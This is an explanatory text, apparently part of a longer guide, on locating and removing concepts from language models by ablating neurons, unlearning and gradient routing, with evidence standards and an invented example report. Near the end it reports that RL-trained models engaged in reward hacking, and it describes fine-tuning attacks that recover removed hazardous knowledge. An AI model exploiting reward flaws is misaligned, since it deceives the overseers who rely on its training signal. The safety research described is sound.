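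Six language models, each with 254 million parameters, were trained on English Wikipedia. Every layer had one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward neurons reserved for biology. In special training steps, biology articles could change only these reserved units, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with the reserved units switched off. The models used these steps for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training. The more a model used them, the further apart its final-layer activations for biology and other text became.

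Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology until its loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. They compared how much each model's loss on unrelated text had risen by that point.

| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled |
|---|---|
| Raise the loss on biology, lower it on other text | about 4 times |
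| Train on other text while moving the weights away from their old values | about 1.3 times |
| RMU | about 4 times |

The second result is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. RMU damaged all the models so little that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology, the first method again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model, while RMU showed no clear pattern.

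The data and methods stayed the same, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the only cause. The special training also concentrated biology in a few units, so it changed both where the model stored that knowledge and how much the knowledge overlapped with the rest. Either way, the engineer cannot fix this with a better ranking, and an existing model has already been trained.

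### Silencing a neuron only part of the time

One possible remedy is to remove only part of what a neuron does. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations for one concept often cluster around a typical value. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these activations, then set the neuron to zero only when its activation falls between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

If a neuron averages 2 for sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range runs from 1 to 3. An activation of 5 on business news stays unchanged, but an activation of 2.5 becomes zero whatever the text is about.

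The table compares this with always zeroing the same neurons, which are half of those in GPT-2's hidden vector and 30 percent of those in Llama-3.2-3B's. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, first for whole neurons and then for ranges.

| Model and task | Target concept | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 / 84.9 | 15.5 / 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 / 73.7 | 10.3 / 4.4 |
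| GPT-2, encyclopaedia categories | 81.0 / 78.2 | 15.4 / 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 / 93.5 | 66.0 / 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 / 79.7 | 69.6 / 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia categories | 99.2 / 98.6 | 91.2 / 66.3 |

Using ranges removed the target about as well and did less damage, but the damage in Llama was still severe. A range cannot separate two concepts that produce the same activations, and concepts overlapped a lot in Llama, although Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited. In 42 percent of the pairwise comparisons between emotions, the overlap was above 75 percent, and in only 4 percent was it below 25 percent.

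On ordinary Wikipedia text, Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 when whole neurons were zeroed, but only to about 8 when just ranges of their activations were zeroed. Some of this benefit may come from zeroing fewer activations, regardless of which ones.

Removing learned features instead of neurons also has side effects that need to be measured. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a category's strongest autoencoder features raised perplexity by 9.5 with a smaller autoencoder and 6.2 with a larger one. Zeroing them only within the category's range raised it by 1.0 and 0.3, with a similar effect on the target category, but accuracy on the other categories still fell by 14 and 10 points.

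### Testing the edited model

After deleting the units on either list, the engineer should ask about the concept in formats the edit did not use, such as paraphrases and multiple-choice questions. The wrong options should include answers that are correct for other questions, so that the engineer can distinguish forgetting from avoiding a particular word.

A new probe trained on the edited model's activations can show whether the concept is still decodable. The engineer should apply it after the last edited layer, so that the activations reflect the whole edit, and test it on held-out examples. A successful probe does not prove that the model still uses the concept, as h₂ in the worked network shows, and a linear probe may fail even though the model still encodes the concept in a form that the probe cannot decode.

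A relearning test is easiest to interpret when the knowledge consists of independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's design. It works less well for a single rule. Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, and after every edit, retraining on half the players restored the answers for the other half, because the model could generalise from the examples. For a broad concept such as French, the engineer would need to give the same training to a similar model that had never learned French. If the edited model learned much faster, some of the concept had probably survived. The retraining data need not contain the removed information. In LACUNA, fine-tuning on other people's profiles recovered the removed personal details.

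Scores on related concepts matter because a general test can miss serious damage. When Haider and colleagues zeroed whole neurons in Llama for one encyclopaedia category at a time, the average MMLU score fell only from 53 to 51 percent, but accuracy on the other categories fell by 91 points.

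## The evidence to require before acting on a ranking

The evidence to require depends on the claim. An engineer can use a list of neurons to detect texts about a concept on fairly light evidence, because a poor list only makes the detector less accurate. Much more evidence is needed before promising that a released model has lost the concept.

### Tests for each claim

| Claim | Evidence to require | What would refute it |
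|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from these units | A probe tested on held-out examples, with a control task | Random units do as well |
| The model uses these units | Ablation, compared with layer-matched random sets | Ablating the random sets does as much |
| Changing these units is enough for an edit | The same comparison, plus side effects and a repeat on another model | The edit breaks something else |
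| The concept is located in these units | All of the above, plus equally flexible edits trained elsewhere | An edit elsewhere works too |
| The concept has been removed | New question formats, fresh probes and a relearning test | The concept comes back |

Most of these requirements exist because some results would have looked convincing without the extra test. Probes on random BERT neurons were also accurate, and trained edits also worked at some random attention heads. After an edit stopped a model from answering *basketball* on the training prompt, the model still got most of its multiple-choice answers right.

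An engineer needs to test a second model only to claim that the method works in general. Eswar and colleagues found that the better of two methods changed from one model to the next, so success on Llama is a poor reason to skip the tests on Qwen. The last claim in the table does not depend on the one above it, because an engineer can remove a concept without finding out where the model stored it.

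The number of random sets matters too. If the chosen units are no better than random ones, they will beat all m random sets with probability 1/(m + 1), which is one in four for three sets and one in twenty for 19. Eswar and colleagues used three sets per topic. For hate requests, the best of the three reached a refusal rate of 0.386, compared with 0.814 for the chosen rows, so chance probably doesn't explain that result.

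Claims about location need more controls, because one other location where the edit works is enough to refute them. If edits work at 5 of every 24 heads, as in Wang and Veitch's experiment, an engineer who tries three random heads has about a 50 percent chance of finding none that work, since (19/24)³ ≈ 0.50. With 20 heads, the chance is about 1 percent.

### What to report

Readers can only judge these claims if they know how the researchers tested them. A report should give:

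- the units scored, including their layer and vector, and how many there were
- the number that summarises the model's output, or the labels for a probe or activation statistic
- the replacement value in any ablation, and the examples behind every comparison
- the number of units selected, k, and how many other settings the researchers tried
- how much the list changes with new random seeds and new samples of text
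- its overlap with a list from another family of methods, next to the overlap of random lists with the same number of units in each layer
- a confidence interval for every effect, and the result for every control, including failures

In their checklist for input scores, Sarpong and Commey also ask authors to say whether they took absolute values.

A confidence interval based on the number of prompts covers only part of the uncertainty. With 500 prompts, a refusal rate near 0.8 has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.035. When Eswar and colleagues scored their edits a second time, alongside the random controls, the rates differed from the first results by 0.01 to 0.08. The rate for legal requests changed by more than the interval allows. Repeating the whole test gives a more realistic range.

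### Standards that researchers have proposed

Eswar and colleagues propose reporting four things when using a ranking to edit a model: whether changing the top units has the intended effect, whether changing random units in the same layers has the same effect, what else the model loses, and whether the result holds on other architectures. Their own study only partly meets this standard, because it ran the random-unit control for refusal with one method on one model.

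Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework with five dimensions. They ask whether a method's scores match the real effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the units explain, how stable the findings are, whether the units cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the explanation. To measure causation, they suggest three scores for a set of units S:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(original)

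sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(original)

specificity = |effect on the target| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

Here M is the model's average performance on the target behaviour, "replaced" means given reference activations, and the sum includes the target.

The necessity score can understate an effect because it doesn't account for guessing. If a model's accuracy on four-way multiple choice falls from 80 to 25 percent, it is doing no better than guessing, but its necessity score is only 1 − 25/80 = 0.69. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both accuracies before dividing would give 1. The specificity score depends on how many other behaviours the researcher tests. With an effect of 0.5 on the target and 0.05 on each of four other behaviours, the score is 0.71, but with twenty others it is 0.33.

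Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with random sets of the same size, though layer-matched sets are a stricter control.

Shared benchmarks include MIB, AxBench, RAVEL and SAEBench. RAVEL swaps activations between inputs to test whether methods can find the features for a given concept, and SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders on tasks such as erasing gender bias. A good benchmark score is a reason to try a method, but it doesn't validate the list of units the method produces for a new concept.

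These recommendations come from researchers and are not binding. Barez and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point, and warn that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

### Is this too much to ask?

The necessity score above measures only whether the model can do without one particular set of neurons, which takes one ablation and some controls. Nobody can prove by trial that no other set would work, because there are about 10¹⁴³ ways to choose fifty neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But trying twenty alternatives is often enough to refute that stronger claim. These tests need only modest compute for models of this size. Eswar and colleagues' 70 refusal edits took about six days on a single GPU.

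Barez and colleagues note that the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. Requiring perfect scores would therefore rule out almost every circuit, so it makes more sense to choose a threshold that suits the purpose before seeing the results.

Eswar and colleagues deliberately don't test for necessity. They argue that pruning and safety editing only need units that work and are better than random ones, and that necessity matters to people who read a list as the model's actual mechanism. This is a good argument when the engineer wants to add a behaviour, because if many different sets of rows can each strengthen refusal, any of them will do. It is weaker when the engineer wants to remove a concept, because if several sets can each supply the concept, the engineer has to deal with all of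 them.

A second attribution method is useful because it may find units that the first one missed, but agreement between the two cannot replace an ablation or a test with planted information. Boglioni and colleagues point out that testing one method against another method's list measures only how far the two agree, and both could be wrong.

Agreement between two methods is some evidence if they make different mistakes. Suppose each method misclassifies 10 percent of the essential units as dispensable. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 percent of these units. If they always fail on the same units, both will be wrong about 10 percent. Two gradient-based methods are more likely to share mistakes, which is a reason to choose the second method from another family.

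### An invented report

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A language model has memorised the home towns of 400 customers of one shop, and a team wants to remove them. The model answers 90 percent of questions about these customers correctly. Before testing, the team decides that the edit must reduce this accuracy to below 45 percent and lower accuracy on 2,000 customers of other shops by at most five points.

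The team ranks the neurons in ten feed-forward layers of 14,336 neurons each, once by difference in means and once by attribution patching, and takes the top 100 in each layer from each ranking. The two lists of 1,000 share 95 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05, while random lists from the same layers would share about seven. When the team repeats the rankings on new samples of text, the new difference-in-means list has an overlap of 0.62 with the original and the new patching list has an overlap of 0.41, so instability explains only part of the disagreement between the methods.

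The table shows accuracy after the team set neurons to zero. The ranges in the third column are 95 percent intervals when the row covers a single set, and the lowest and highest results when it covers 20 sets.

| Neurons zeroed | This shop's customers | Range | Other shops' customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87–93% | 88% |
| Difference in means, 1,000 | 87% | 83–90% | 87% |
| Attribution patching, 1,000 | 36% | 31–41% | 85% |
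| The 95 on both lists | 88% | 84–91% | 88% |
| 20 layer-matched random sets of 1,000 | 88% | 86–90% | 87% |
| Union of the two lists, 1,905 | 12% | 9–16% | 75% |
| Patching list plus 905 random neurons, 20 sets | 34% | 31–36% | 83% |

The two lists lower accuracy by 3 and 54 points separately, but by 78 points together. Adding random neurons to the patching list has little effect, so the difference-in-means neurons probably act as backups for the patching neurons. The team would have missed this if it had only tested the lists separately.

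It then runs the remaining tests and reports on each claim.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The difference-in-means neurons show whether a text is about this shop's customers | Passes: a probe is 98% accurate on new texts, compared with 86% for random neurons and 60% on a control task |
| The model uses the difference-in-means neurons | Fails for this list alone: 87% is within the range for random sets |
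| The model uses the patching neurons | Passes: 36% is far below the range for random sets |
| Zeroing the patching neurons is enough for the edit | Passes on this model, but on a second model accuracy falls only from 86% to 71% |
| The home towns are located in the patching neurons | Fails: trained edits at 14 of 20 random sets also meet the team's target |
| Zeroing the union removes the home towns | Fails: the model still gets 58% of multiple-choice questions right, and a fresh probe identifies the right region out of four for 61% of customers |

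The relearning test confirms the last failure. After fine-tuning on 200 of the customers, the edited model names the right town for 73 percent of the other 200. A similar model that never saw the records gets 4 percent right after the same fine-tuning. The team can conclude that zeroing the patching neurons makes this model much worse at naming the towns, but not that the model no longer stores that information.

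### When two tested rankings still disagree

The obvious next step is to test the union of the two lists, which can expose backups that testing either list alone would miss. However, the union also does more damage. In the invented report, it lowered the score on other shops' customers by 13 points, well over the limit, compared with 3 for the patching list. The team could drop neurons from the union until the damage is acceptable, as long as it keeps some unused questions for the final test.

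The intersection is better for listing units that are safe to change. When Eswar and colleagues removed only the rows that both of their methods ranked as unimportant, Llama's perplexity hardly changed. But the intersection is often too small to be useful as a list of units to delete. Deleting the team's 95 shared neurons had no measurable effect.

Each list may also capture only part of a larger structure. Eswar and colleagues cite studies that variously trace refusal to a single direction in the residual stream, several independent directions, or one neuron. They suggest that several directions would explain why many different sets of rows can strengthen refusal. An engineer who suspects this can edit the directions, using random directions as controls, or retrain a whole layer, using other layers as controls.

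Training the whole model to forget the concept, without locating it first, is also reasonable. Located vectors did no better than random ones in Lee and colleagues' tests, and training the whole model worked nearly as well as training the best choice of layers in Guo and colleagues' basketball experiment. The retrained model still has to pass the relearning test.

### Confining knowledge during training

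Developers who know in advance what they may want to remove can avoid the search. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, so that it never spreads through the model. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which parameters each training example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version. As in Wybitul and colleagues' biology models, labelled examples of the concept change only a few reserved attention heads and neurons, and the model learns to work without those units. After training, the researchers set the reserved units to zero.

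One method removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to reach the level of a normally trained model, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. After unlearning with RMU, it took only 50 steps. The method required about 5 to 6 percent more computing power for the same general performance.

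Imperfect labels do less harm than one might expect. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved units, the model performed about as well on Spanish as if it had trained normally on less than 1 percent of that unlabelled text. Once the reserved units specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish seems to change mostly those units too.

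In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To measure what remains after removing a module, they calculated the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on that subject. With labels on only half the data, the figure was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. The figure would not be zero even for a model that had never seen virology, because it could still predict many of the words in a virology paper. With complete labels the two methods performed about equally, but filtering requires a new training run for each combination of subjects. They also tested a fine-tuning attack, which used only about half a million tokens,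 and they expect a larger one to recover more of the removed knowledge.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) move knowledge after ordinary training. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, trains them to take over a hazardous subject, and then deletes them. A light round of RMU then removes what is left of that knowledge.

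On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing scores 25 percent, REX lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions then raised it to 42.8 percent. With RMU alone, fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. But the added experts were still in the model during fine-tuning and could absorb biology-related updates, and Jin and colleagues deleted them again afterwards. The comparison therefore applies to a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it, and provides little evidence about an outsider who fine-tunes the released version. REX also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, while RMU left it unchanged.

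Jin and colleagues also ran a layer-matched control on another model, Intern-S2, before the cleanup. Deleting the added experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from each layer left it at 78.9 percent, averaged over five seeds. The added experts therefore held some of the knowledge, but most of it was elsewhere. The score fell to 29.6 percent only after the cleanup, and fine-tuning then raised it to 55.0 percent.

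In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea during reinforcement learning to remove unwanted behaviour from models with up to 8 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved parameters cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) to nearly zero.

All these methods require someone to decide during training what to confine, and to label at least some examples of it. Roland and colleagues add that there may be no clean way to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.
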